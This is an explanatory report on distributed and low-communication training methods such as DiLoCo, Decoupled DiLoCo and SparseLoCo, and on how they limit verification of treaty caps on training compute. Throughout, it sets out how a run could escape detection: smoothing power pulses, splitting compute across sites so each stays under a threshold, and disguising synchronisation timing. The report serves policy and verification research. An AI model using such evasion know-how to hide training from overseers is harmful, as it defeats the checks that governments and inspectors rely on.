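# Distributed and low-communication training and the limits of AI verification pilots

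## What a verification pilot shows and how training can be spread over distance

A verification pilot tests a method for checking from outside what a set of AI chips is doing. Usually the aim is to tell whether the chips are training a large model or only running finished ones (inference). Interest in such methods comes from proposals for international agreements that would ban or license the largest training runs, since a government that signs one will want evidence that the other side is complying. No such agreement is in force. In November 2026 the United States and China were still discussing incident warnings and ways of testing models, and according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), their channel for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet operational.

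The pilots are small. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned testbed that starts with two servers of eight Nvidia H100 chips each. It will test three claims. Lucid's example of a claim is "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". The host institute will run an independent red team, which tries to break the system using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance. Amodo, the hardware firm behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot for recomputation, in which a verifier reruns part of the declared work and compares the results.

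Lucid's example concerns one cluster. If a detector passes that test, the claim that it would catch frontier training anywhere still assumes that training elsewhere resembles the training in the test in whatever the detector measures. That assumption could fail if the training differs in scale, uses unfamiliar chips, or is spread over long distances. Engineers can now train a single model on groups of chips that sit on different continents and exchange data only occasionally.

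### What an agreement would have to check

One goal of verification is to confirm that no known chips are carrying out a training run above an agreed size, measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides this into three steps. The verifier locates the chips, excludes facilities too small to support a large run, and then checks that the remaining facilities are not carrying one out.

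Proposed treaties differ widely on how much compute a training run may use, and so on how large an operation verifiers would have to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four leave the limit unspecified. The other four would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and three of those also set a lower threshold, between 10²² and 10²⁵, above which a run needs a licence or monitoring. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the lowest limits. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. It would monitor runs above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s, housed in a couple of servers, could complete in about a week. At the same rate per chip, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would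 occupy some 110,000 H100s, enough to fill a very large campus, for a hundred days.

A threshold of this kind applies to the whole run, wherever it happens, while instruments are installed at particular sites. Scher and Thiergart recognised that this is a problem for the step in which the verifier sets small sites aside, because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Without restrictions, they expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres, where training is easiest, but an agreement prohibiting such runs would give anyone who still wants one a reason to spread it out. The way big laboratories train today is therefore a weak guide to what a verifier would face.

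### One step of ordinary training

Most of what a detector can pick up follows from the way large-scale training normally works. A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time. To put many chips to work at once, engineers make *k* copies of the model, place each copy on its own group of chips, and give each one a different share of the training text. This is data parallelism. A single step goes like this:

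1. In the forward pass, each copy works through its share of the text and predicts every next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software scores how wrong the predictions were.
2. In the backward pass, each copy works back through the network and computes a gradient: for every weight, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the error. This takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass.
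3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them, an operation that engineers call an all-reduce.
4. Every copy applies the same averaged correction, after which all *k* copies are identical again and the next step can begin.

Write θ for the weights, *g*ᵢ for the gradient from copy *i*, and η for the step size. In the simplest case the update is

θ ← θ − η · (1/*k*) Σᵢ *g*ᵢ

Practical optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the correction using a running record of earlier gradients, but the copies exchange the same thing. The procedure is synchronous, so no copy starts step 101 until the slowest one has delivered its gradient for step 100. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one more, so the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting for communication.

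### Three signatures

Because thousands of chips compute together and then pause together, the run's electricity use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe a cycle of about one second, with high power draw while the chips compute and low draw while they communicate. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the compute-heavy part at 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. For a job on 50,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), *EasyRider* (2026) gives a draw of 35 megawatts during computing and 7 during communication.

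The method is attractive because a verifier needs only a power meter outside the operator's control to record the power swings that training causes. But operators have their own reasons to smooth them out, since swings that large can destabilise the grid and damage equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports a software smoother that completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster. A smooth power reading is therefore weak evidence that no training is happening, even when the operator has nothing to hide.

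Traffic between chips comes from the same exchange of gradients, and simple arithmetic gives its size. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work it through for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. A gradient contains one number per weight. At two bytes per number,

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 1.342 × 10¹² bytes

or about 1.34 terabytes, and each group of chips that holds a copy of the model has to send that much and receive that much at every step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the average is about 270 gigabytes a second, both directions together.

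Copies of a model that only serve users take in requests and send out answers, with no gradients to exchange and no dependence on one another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a unit of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, would transfer 1.4 megabytes a second. They warn that their estimates are imprecise, and the ten-second training step is only an order-of-magnitude figure. Still, the training and serving figures differ by a factor of well over 100,000, so only a very large error would close the gap. Several proposals to cap the bandwidth between groups of chips rely on this difference.

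The remaining signature is activity on each chip. Nvidia's processors have built-in counters, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second, on single chips and on servers with up to eight. The counters cover measurements such as power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory in use and how busy the processor is. They record nothing about the text or the weights, but they do register how hard the chip is working. Training includes a backward pass and inference does not, and the extra arithmetic uses energy however the operator schedules the work. Because the operator controls the hardware, the verifier also needs some assurance that nobody has switched off the counters or altered the readings. A meter clamped to a supply cable avoids this problem.

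### DiLoCo: training with rare exchanges

Ordinary data parallelism works only over very fast links. Kryś and colleagues show why with another calculation, in which exchanging data over the public internet takes 60 seconds and a batch still takes four. Chips that exchange data after every batch do useful work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25 per cent of the time. If they exchange data after every 500 batches instead, they work for 2,000 seconds and wait for 60, which raises their useful time to 97 per cent.

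But copies that train alone for a long time drift apart, and combining them naively damages the model. *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication), by Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), introduced a method that avoids most of this damage for language models. It adapts federated averaging, which other researchers had devised for training on people's phones without collecting the data stored there. Current low-communication training largely derives from DiLoCo.

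The chips are divided into *k* islands, with fast links within each island and slow links between them. Every round begins with all the islands holding the same weights θ. Each island then trains by itself for *H* steps, called inner steps, on its own share of the data, using AdamW much as it would in any other run. At the end of these steps, the islands hold *k* different sets of weights, θ₁ to θₖ.

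Each island now subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference θ − θᵢ does the job that a gradient does in ordinary training, although it sums up *H* steps of movement instead of measuring one slope, and researchers therefore call it a pseudo-gradient (Douillard and colleagues write "outer gradient"). The islands average their pseudo-gradients:

Δ = (1/*k*) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

A second optimiser, the outer one, then uses the average to correct the weights that all the islands shared at the start of the round:

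θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Every island receives θ_new, and the next round begins. After *T* rounds an island has taken *N* = *T* × *H* inner steps and has communicated *T* times.

Suppose a single weight starts a round at 1.00, one island moves it to 0.90, and another moves it to 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so their average, Δ, is 0.08. In federated averaging, the outer optimiser subtracts Δ from the starting weight, giving 0.92, the average of the two islands' values. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly in this setting. They got their best results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. Its common form keeps a running total *m*, updates it with *m* ← μ*m* + Δ, and then sets θ_new = θ − η(Δ + μ*m*). Their settings were μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7.

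DiLoCo is equivalent to standard data parallelism when it uses plain gradient descent both within and between islands and the synchronisation interval, *H*, is 1. Training *k* copies requires *k* × *N* gradient transfers over the run with the standard method and *k* × *N*/*H* with DiLoCo, so traffic between islands is inversely proportional to *H*. The following table applies this to the earlier 671-billion-weight model, again with ten-second steps, two bytes per weight, and sent and received data counted together.

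| Steps between exchanges (*H*) | Time between exchanges | Average traffic per island |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 270 GB/s |
| 50 | 8 minutes | 5.4 GB/s |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 0.54 GB/s |
| 2,000 | 5.6 hours | 0.13 GB/s |

The average rate in the last row is still about ninety times the 1.4 megabytes a second of the inference example. But the data travel in bursts of 1.34 terabytes each way, with long gaps between them, so what a monitor records depends on how often it samples and over what period it totals the traffic. These figures are also hypothetical and assume a very large model. Nobody in 2023 had run DiLoCo on anything close to that size.

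Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million weights on eight islands. They first trained it in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then with DiLoCo for 64,000 more at *H* = 500, which required 128 exchanges instead of 64,000. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and running time. The choice of *H* = 500 was not critical, since raising *H* from 50 to 1,000 cut communication to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

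In another experiment, the researchers randomly discarded each island's contribution half of the time and let the island continue from its own weights. Perplexity rose by 2.1 per cent. Such a run can evidently work with exchanges that are irregular as well as rare, so a monitor trying to detect one cannot count on regular traffic every *H* steps.

The paper acknowledges clear limits to its evidence. The models ranged from 60 to 400 million weights, while the best models at the time were about a thousand times larger. Gains tailed off beyond eight islands. The algorithm also assumed islands of equal speed, since faster islands would otherwise have to wait for slower ones. The method saves time but uses compute less efficiently. When the researchers spent the same compute on eight times as many consecutive updates, perplexity fell to 14.72, though the run took eight times as long. Spreading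 a run over islands may therefore require more total FLOP to reach a given quality, which slightly helps any rule that counts FLOP. Later variants reduce the waiting between islands or shrink the messages, so the 2023 numbers are best read as a starting point.

### One operator or many

People often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, and Kryś and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop this. They define distributed training as combining physically distant pools of compute under one central coordinator, and decentralised training as using pools contributed by a community without such a coordinator. They place known models on a grid by number of locations and number of parties. xAI's Grok 3 was trained by one party in one place, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by one party in several places. INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights from the start-up Prime Intellect, was trained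 by many parties in many places. The fourth box, for many parties in one place, contains only a question mark.

Large companies train across several sites mainly because of electricity, while the projects that pool chips from many owners talk more about open access and a counterweight to the big firms. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the biggest training runs of the time used well above 100 megawatts, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and few places can deliver that through one connection. Besides GPT-4.5, they name Google's Gemini 1.5 as a model trained across data centres, but note that the distances are not public. Their slides show a group of Google data centres in Iowa and Nebraska on a scale of about 100 kilometres.

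According to the paper, no training protocol had become fully decentralised by 2025, because some organisation still coordinated the chips or the synchronisation passed through one server. The paper nevertheless classes INTELLECT-1 as decentralised because it had many contributors, so in practice the label depends mostly on the number of owners. This is probably the more useful test for verification. A distributed run has one operator, who can declare all the sites or conceal some, whereas the chips in a decentralised run belong to many people, possibly in many countries, and it may be unclear whom an inspector should ask.

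Training can be distributed across distant sites and still exchange gradients at every step. A rich company can lease unused optical cable between its campuses, and Kryś and colleagues cite analysis suggesting that such links could carry enough data for training over long distances. Low-communication methods make long-distance training practical without such cables, and volunteers on ordinary internet connections almost have to use them. INTELLECT-1, for example, synchronised once every 38 minutes. A pilot that includes two distant sites has therefore not necessarily tested low-communication training, and it matters a great deal whether it has.

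### What stays local and what fades

DiLoCo changes how islands communicate with each other but leaves training within each island mostly unchanged. Douillard and colleagues point out that each worker can use standard data and model parallelism for its inner steps (model parallelism divides a single copy of the model among several chips). An island of several thousand chips would still run forward and backward passes in lockstep and pause at every step to exchange gradients over its fast internal links.

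The local signatures therefore have a fair chance of surviving. The power draw of a large island should still rise and fall with each inner step, and traffic among its chips should still be heavy. Each chip still carries out the backward pass, so its counters should look much as they do in any other training job. These inferences from the algorithm need testing, and they weaken as islands shrink. The power swings of an eight-chip island in one server would be hard to detect with a meter at the data centre's entrance, and its heaviest traffic may stay inside the server. Kimpson and colleagues say that a run which abandons synchronous iteration lies outside the population they tested. In a DiLoCo run, the chips within an island still iterate synchronously, so their detector might well work there, but their results don't show this.

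The signs that several sites belong to one run are in a worse position. When a job synchronises at every step across several campuses, all of them follow the same clock. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, built a detector on this fact, for grid operators who worry about simultaneous swings and with no arms-control purpose in mind. It takes the power readings of *N* substations, one per second, and computes the share of their total variation that a single common pattern explains. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, and the sites vary by equal amounts, the index is

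SI = (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

With three sites and a correlation of 0.9 the index is 0.93. With no correlation it is 0.33, the lowest value possible. In tests on a real-time simulator of a power grid with three AI data centres, the method separated synchronised from normal periods by a wide margin. (Chaudhary and colleagues describe communication as a spike in power where the other papers describe a dip. The index needs only that the sites move together, so the disagreement matters less than it might.)

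If the same three sites exchange weights only once every 500 steps, nothing keeps their steps synchronized between exchanges. Slight differences in hardware, temperature or load will make the steps drift out of time, and the index should fall towards one third for most of the run. The sites will still pause at around the same moment every hour or so and send a burst of data to one another. A verifier with instruments at all three sites and on the links between them could look for these simultaneous pauses and bursts, but a verifier at one site would see only a training job that stops briefly now and then. Kryś and colleagues think that operators could probably disguise even the timing of the exchanges.

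Local detection is still useful despite this. Rahman and Tajdari note that schemes for catching a run divided among several cloud providers depend on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips. A verifier must then add up the compute across providers to tell whether the run exceeds a threshold. If somebody trained a model with the compute of DeepSeek-V3, split equally across eight sites, each site would perform 3.75 × 10²³ FLOP. Detectors at all eight could correctly report training, but no site would show a run above a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To find the violation, the verifier would have to know about all eight sites and have grounds for treating their work as a single run.

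## Decoupled DiLoCo and training across one operator's data centres

DiLoCo cut the traffic between islands in 2023, but the islands still had to synchronise at every exchange. Faster islands waited for the slowest, and a breakdown on one could hold up all the others. Researchers at Google have since removed this waiting in two stages. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) let the islands keep training while data were in transit, and Decoupled DiLoCo (April 2026) let them run at different speeds, drop out and rejoin. Google has tried Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions of the United States, so it gives a fair idea of what one large operator could do with data centres it already owns.

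### Sending the model in pieces

In the original method, each island sends all its weight changes at once, which needs either a fast link or a long pause. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how Streaming DiLoCo spreads out this traffic by dividing the weights into *P* fragments and sending each at a different point in the cycle of *H* steps. With 24 fragments and *H* = 24, the islands send one fragment at every step, and each fragment is updated once every 24 steps. The total traffic is the same as DiLoCo's at the same *H*, but the peak is roughly a twenty-fourth as high. The islands also keep computing after they send a fragment and add the merged version a few steps later, which reduces quality only slightly if the delay is short.

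Streaming DiLoCo still requires the islands to stay synchronized, which wastes a lot of computing time at scale because chips fail. If one chip runs for an average time *t* between interruptions, a cluster of *N* chips runs for an average of only *t*/*N*. If each chip averages a year between failures, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds, and a synchronous job has to stop or reconfigure each time.

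### How learners and syncer work together

In Decoupled DiLoCo the islands, which the paper calls learners, have no direct dealings with each other except when one is recovering from a long absence. They exchange fragments with a "syncer", a program that holds the master copy of the model and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. With *M* learners, training goes like this:

1. Each learner trains on its own share of the data and waits for nobody. After every step it reports how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received each fragment.
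2. When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer waits until at least *K* of the *M* learners have reported. This minimum is the quorum. In most of the experiments *M* was 8 and *K* was 1, so a single working learner was enough to keep the run going.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges their versions, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the result.
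5. Each learner overwrites its own copy of the fragment when the new one arrives, and carries on.

The extra wait in step 3, the grace window, has to fit inside time that nobody would otherwise use. If a merged fragment is due back after τ steps, the slack is

slack = τ × (time per step) − (time to reach quorum + time to synchronise)

If τ = 2, each step takes three seconds, reaching a quorum takes one second and synchronising takes two seconds, the slack is three seconds. The syncer may use some fraction of that slack.

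Learners that run at different speeds should not count equally in the merge, so the syncer gives each one a weight:

*w* = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose a healthy learner takes 24 steps of a million tokens each. Counting tokens in millions, its weight is 24 × 1 = 24. A learner on slower chips that takes only 12 of these steps gets 12. A third learner that has lost half its chips but still takes 24 steps processes half a million tokens per step, or 12 million in total, and gets 12 × 0.5 = 6. An offline learner gets zero. When it returns after a long absence, it copies the current model weights and optimiser state from a healthy learner while the others keep training.

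The learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average of *M* of them is shorter than each one by a factor of about √*M*. With eight learners, the average is only about a third as long. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised a small model's average text score from 52.7 to 54.5.

### Failures, quality and mixed chips

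The team used on the order of a thousand real chips, reduced the data per step to match, and ran a script simulating the failures a far larger cluster might have. They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps. The following table assumes one interruption per chip per year.

| Simulated chips | One synchronous job | One synchronous job that can continue without failed chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners |
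|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Google DeepMind's website announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), includes a chart comparing 27 per cent for the weaker of the two synchronous baselines with 88 per cent for Decoupled DiLoCo. The paper's headline comparison is 58 per cent against 88.

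Even that gap depends on an assumption that the paper itself calls aggressive. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's latest training runs went about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, or more than five years per chip. Meta has since raised this to over 54,000. At that rate a million GPUs would fail about as often as 160,000 of the simulated chips, where the table's first row gives 88 per cent without decoupling and 98 per cent with it. Meta may count interruptions differently, so this conversion is rough, but it suggests that a well-run cluster of a million chips would gain about ten points from decoupling rather than thirty. That would still be a serious reason to switch for an operator spending billions on chips.

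Decoupled DiLoCo nearly matched ordinary data parallelism in model quality. With a model of 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, data parallelism averaged 70.1 on seven text benchmarks and 58.7 on seven vision benchmarks. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8 and 58.8 without failures, and 69.8 and 58.6 with failures at the rate expected with 1.2 million chips. Results were mixed after further training to make the models more useful, with the Decoupled DiLoCo model scoring nearly three points lower on a test of knowledge and more than eleven points higher on school mathematics.

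These comparisons stop at 9 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. One result gives some reason to expect the method to work in larger runs. A model of 2 billion weights scored slightly lower on text than its synchronous counterpart after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1) and slightly higher after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). But quality fell a little with sixteen learners, so an operator can't keep dividing a run into smaller pieces without losing some quality.

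The researchers also mixed two types of Google's TPU chips in one run, with four learners on each. The slowest learners ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the team deliberately added another 10 per cent of variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84 per cent. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100 per cent, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer was usually merging the work of a single learner. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 while goodput stayed at 100 per cent.

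In another experiment, the team added and removed learners during training to imitate spare chips that become free at night. Runs started with four learners and at times had as many as sixteen. The experiment held total compute fixed, and model quality barely changed. The largest additions cut training time by 38 per cent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 20 per cent for data parallelism. The smaller additions made data parallelism slower than with its original chips alone, because bringing in the new chips took more time than they saved.

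### Four regions over ordinary links

To test training over long distances, the team trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight learners across the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the sites communicated at 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), a rate that existing connections between data centres can usually supply.

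This was enough because the learners exchange the model one fragment at a time. At two bytes per weight, the whole model is 24 gigabytes and would take 38 to 96 seconds to cross such a link. A single fragment, a twenty-fourth of that, takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, before any overhead. In the experiment, the exchange fitted within one training step, and the distributed run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre.

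The announcement also reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. The paper puts the difference at more than 10 to 20 times but calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the team had made no effort to obtain more than the minimum bandwidth, and anyone planning a large synchronous run would arrange better links first. The paper reports step times for this run, but its quality comparisons come from other models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one operator can train over modest links without losing speed, but much weaker evidence of how a frontier model trained this way would turn out.

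Core Automation reported a longer-distance run in November 2026, training a model with about 32 billion weights on two clusters some 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25 Gbps link. The results are self-reported. The distance itself is a small obstacle, since a signal in optical fibre covers it in under a tenth of a second. Bandwidth matters far more, because at two bytes per weight a full copy of the model would take about 20 seconds to cross the link. Exchanging a full copy at every step would leave the chips idle much of the time unless the steps were very long.

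The most awkward feature of Decoupled DiLoCo for a verifier is its steady traffic between sites. Ordinary DiLoCo should leave a trace of bursts and simultaneous pauses at all sites. With 24 balanced fragments, each learner sends a piece of the model at every step, and the learners do not pause to send it. In the earlier example of a 671-billion-weight model with ten-second steps, each learner would send and receive about 11 gigabytes a second in a fairly steady stream, still some 8,000 times the traffic of the inference example. Compressing the updates from 16 bits to 4 could cut this to a quarter, and in a small model it raised the error on data held back from training by only 0.09 per cent. A monitor on the links between sites would therefore have plenty of traffic to measure, though a steady stream may be harder to tell from other bulk transfers than an hourly burst. The power cycle inside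 each learner should remain, as in ordinary DiLoCo.

### Ten gigawatts with an exchange at every step

An operator with enough money can avoid low-communication methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, examines what it would take to train one model on 10 gigawatts of computing spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would be near gas power plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, along 4,800 kilometres of new fibre. Epoch uses "decentralized" to mean training at many sites under one company, which this report calls distributed training.

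Epoch assumes about 3.7 million GPUs and a model of 72 trillion weights. In a hundred days they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run known at the time. From published work on how much data a model can usefully process per step, Epoch arrives at 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds. It allows 5 per cent on top of that for communication, or 250 milliseconds per step, and checks the budget in two parts:

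- Signals in fibre take 5 microseconds per kilometre, so 4,800 kilometres cost 24 milliseconds.
- At two bytes per weight the gradients come to 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. Over links of 6 petabits per second, they take 192 milliseconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, just inside the limit. Six petabits per second is thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable and more than a million times the rate Google used for its 12-billion-weight run. But Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The calculation is theoretical and leaves out the daily difficulty of keeping 23 sites synchronised. Epoch expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can find the power.

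In Epoch's example, the smallest site, at 300 megawatts, would do about 3 per cent of the work, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That exceeds the highest limit in any of the treaty proposals, 10²⁷ FLOP, so a verifier who measured the compute at any one site would find a violation. Adding up compute across sites matters most for runs only moderately above a limit, like the DeepSeek-V3-sized run split eight ways.

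### What frontier developers have disclosed

Frontier developers have published some details of training across several buildings, but much less about training across distant campuses. In Meta's account of Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio, Lee and colleagues report that the company trained its Muse models on the first phase, and that the cluster now links hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings. Meta plans to reach about a million, "all functioning in lockstep", which is synchronous training on one campus. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data-centre buildings, which also synchronised before each update of the weights.

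Evidence for longer distances comes mainly from tests and plans. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 model, with 340 billion weights, on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96 per cent of the speed it had measured at one site. Epoch describes this run, too, as combining gradients at every step. The result limits the significance of Decoupled DiLoCo's twentyfold advantage, because the synchronous method lost less than 4 per cent of its speed with suitable links. Microsoft has said it wants a network for training across several regions. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, forecast that Google would combine four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, up to about 50 miles apart, into a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026, but this does not show that a training run took place across them.

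OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is probably the best-known candidate for a frontier model trained at several sites, though its position in Kryś and colleagues' grid does not show how often the sites exchanged data. None of these accounts describes a frontier model trained with DiLoCo or one of its successors. Douillard writes that near-perfect synchronisation works very well for today's best models and presents the new method as preparation for larger ones. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these details private, so the published record may lag behind what they do.

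### Ordinary reasons to use several sites

Epoch AI reports that in the United States a request to connect a load above 200 megawatts can take more than 55 months, and that utilities hesitate to build lines and plants for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Both problems push companies to spread training across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track who is training frontier models when companies do this.

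Suppliers have begun to sell equipment for linking distant data centres. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced in July that it had joined two clusters 52 miles apart into one for the cloud provider WhiteFiber, at 111 terabits per second, and called this the first commercial deployment of its kind. The claim comes from a press release and the customer isn't a frontier developer, but the stated motive, limited power at a single site, is the same. By November, Cisco and Marvell were developing similar products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

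Resilience is a less straightforward motive because it depends on the training method. Epoch counts reliability as a disadvantage of using many sites, since each added long cable can break and stop a synchronous run. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a broken cable only removes one learner from the run temporarily. An operator worried about failures therefore has a reason to adopt asynchronous training, and putting the learners in different regions then adds little difficulty. The same system can also use older chips and capacity that would otherwise be idle overnight.

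A verifier should therefore expect to find multi-site training at companies that are hiding nothing. If it raised an alarm whenever two facilities worked on the same model, the false-alarm rate per site could become very high as the practice spreads. It would make more sense for operators to declare each run with all its sites, and for the verifier to check the total across them. The list would need regular updates. In Google's experiment with spare chips, the number of learners rose from four to as many as sixteen and fell again during a single run, so an inspector who relied on the first day's list could have missed three-quarters of the learners at the busiest times.

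Recomputation, the method that Amodo is piloting, also becomes harder. The order of events is fixed in a synchronous run, but the result of a Decoupled DiLoCo run depends on which learners reported in time for each merge. A verifier who reran part of the work from the data and code alone would therefore probably get different weights. For debugging, Google built the system to record an "event tape" of every exchange, failure and token count, and a rerun that follows the tape reproduces the original weights bit for bit. A cooperative operator could give this tape to a verifier. Since the operator also writes the tape, the verifier would still have to compare its token counts with independent measurements of how long and how hard the chips at each site were running.

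## Covenant-72B and other runs by many owners over the internet

Google owned every chip in its four-region experiment, but other groups have trained models over the public internet on machines that belong to other people. In March 2026 one of these groups, Covenant AI, released Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion weights, and called its training run the largest of this kind to date. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, whereas earlier projects had approved their participants in advance (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*).

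### Who took part

Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, which ruled out home computers. Each peer held a complete copy of the model, spread over its chips, and so corresponds to one island in DiLoCo. The peers coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for supplying computing to AI projects.

Peers could join and leave freely. On average, 24.4 peers were submitting updates in each round of training. Each round used updates from at most 20 of them, and from 16.9 on average, so a replacement was usually available when a peer dropped out. At least 70 peers contributed over the run. The true number may be higher, because Lidin and colleagues counted identifiers on the blockchain, which can change owners. Because fewer peers took part than the team needed, the team extended the learning-rate schedule by 13,500 steps to reach its target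 number of tokens.

Each round had 20 minutes of training (30 inner steps), followed by an exchange that took 70 seconds on average. Peers therefore spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing. The run lasted about 6,190 rounds, which would take 91 days at that pace.

### Compressing the updates

At four bytes per weight, one peer's update would be 291 gigabytes. Covenant AI reduced this with SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo in which each peer does the following:

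1. It computes its pseudo-gradient Δ, as in DiLoCo.
2. It adds 95 per cent of *e*, the store of changes that it left unsent in earlier rounds.
3. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the 64 largest in each block, ignoring signs.
4. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and sends them along with their positions.
5. It keeps whatever it did not send, including the rounding errors, as the new *e*.

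With *Q* for the rounding, this is

sent = *Q*(Top-64(0.95*e* + Δ))

*e*_new = 0.95*e* + Δ − sent

The last step, error feedback, makes such severe compression tolerable. Suppose a weight changes by 0.01 in every round, too little to reach the top 64. The stored change grows to 0.0195 in the second round and 0.0285 in the third, and would approach 0.2, so it has a good chance of being large enough to send at some point. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which uses this store in place of DiLoCo's outer momentum, since both carry over movement from earlier rounds.

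A block of 4,096 numbers normally takes up 131,072 bits. SparseLoCo sends only 64 of those numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits, which is 146 times less. Because the peers exchange updates only every 30 steps, total traffic is about 4,400 times lower than if they sent full gradients at every step.

Each peer's update is then about 2 gigabytes, so with 20 peers, each must download 38 gigabytes from the other 19. Lidin and colleagues give bandwidth limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At that download speed, 38 gigabytes would take ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with an exchange of 70 seconds. The numbers roughly fit if the unit is really megabytes. A peer could then download at up to 4 gigabits per second, which is similar to Google's links between regions and much faster than most home connections.

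### Checking strangers' work

Offering rewards to anyone who joins a training run attracts people who want to be paid without doing the training. Covenant AI dealt with this through Gauntlet, a system in which a validator scores participants' updates and picks which to use. In the main test, the validator measures the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying a participant's update. It does this both with data it had assigned to that participant and with other data. If the update helps more on the other data, the participant gets a negative score, because they probably copied someone else or ignored their assigned data.

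Only some peers undergo this test in each round, but all undergo quicker checks, such as whether they are online and in step with the main model. A running ranking reduces the effect of luck in any one round. The system also rescales updates against their median size so that no single peer can dominate the average. Gauntlet gives good evidence that an update came from useful training, but no evidence of where the chips are or who owns them, which a treaty inspector would also want to know.

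### The quality of the finished model

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Covenant-72B's training compute was about

6 × 72.7 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That amount of compute is nearly half of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest limit in the treaty proposals, and 48 times the level at which the draft treaty that sets this limit would begin monitoring.

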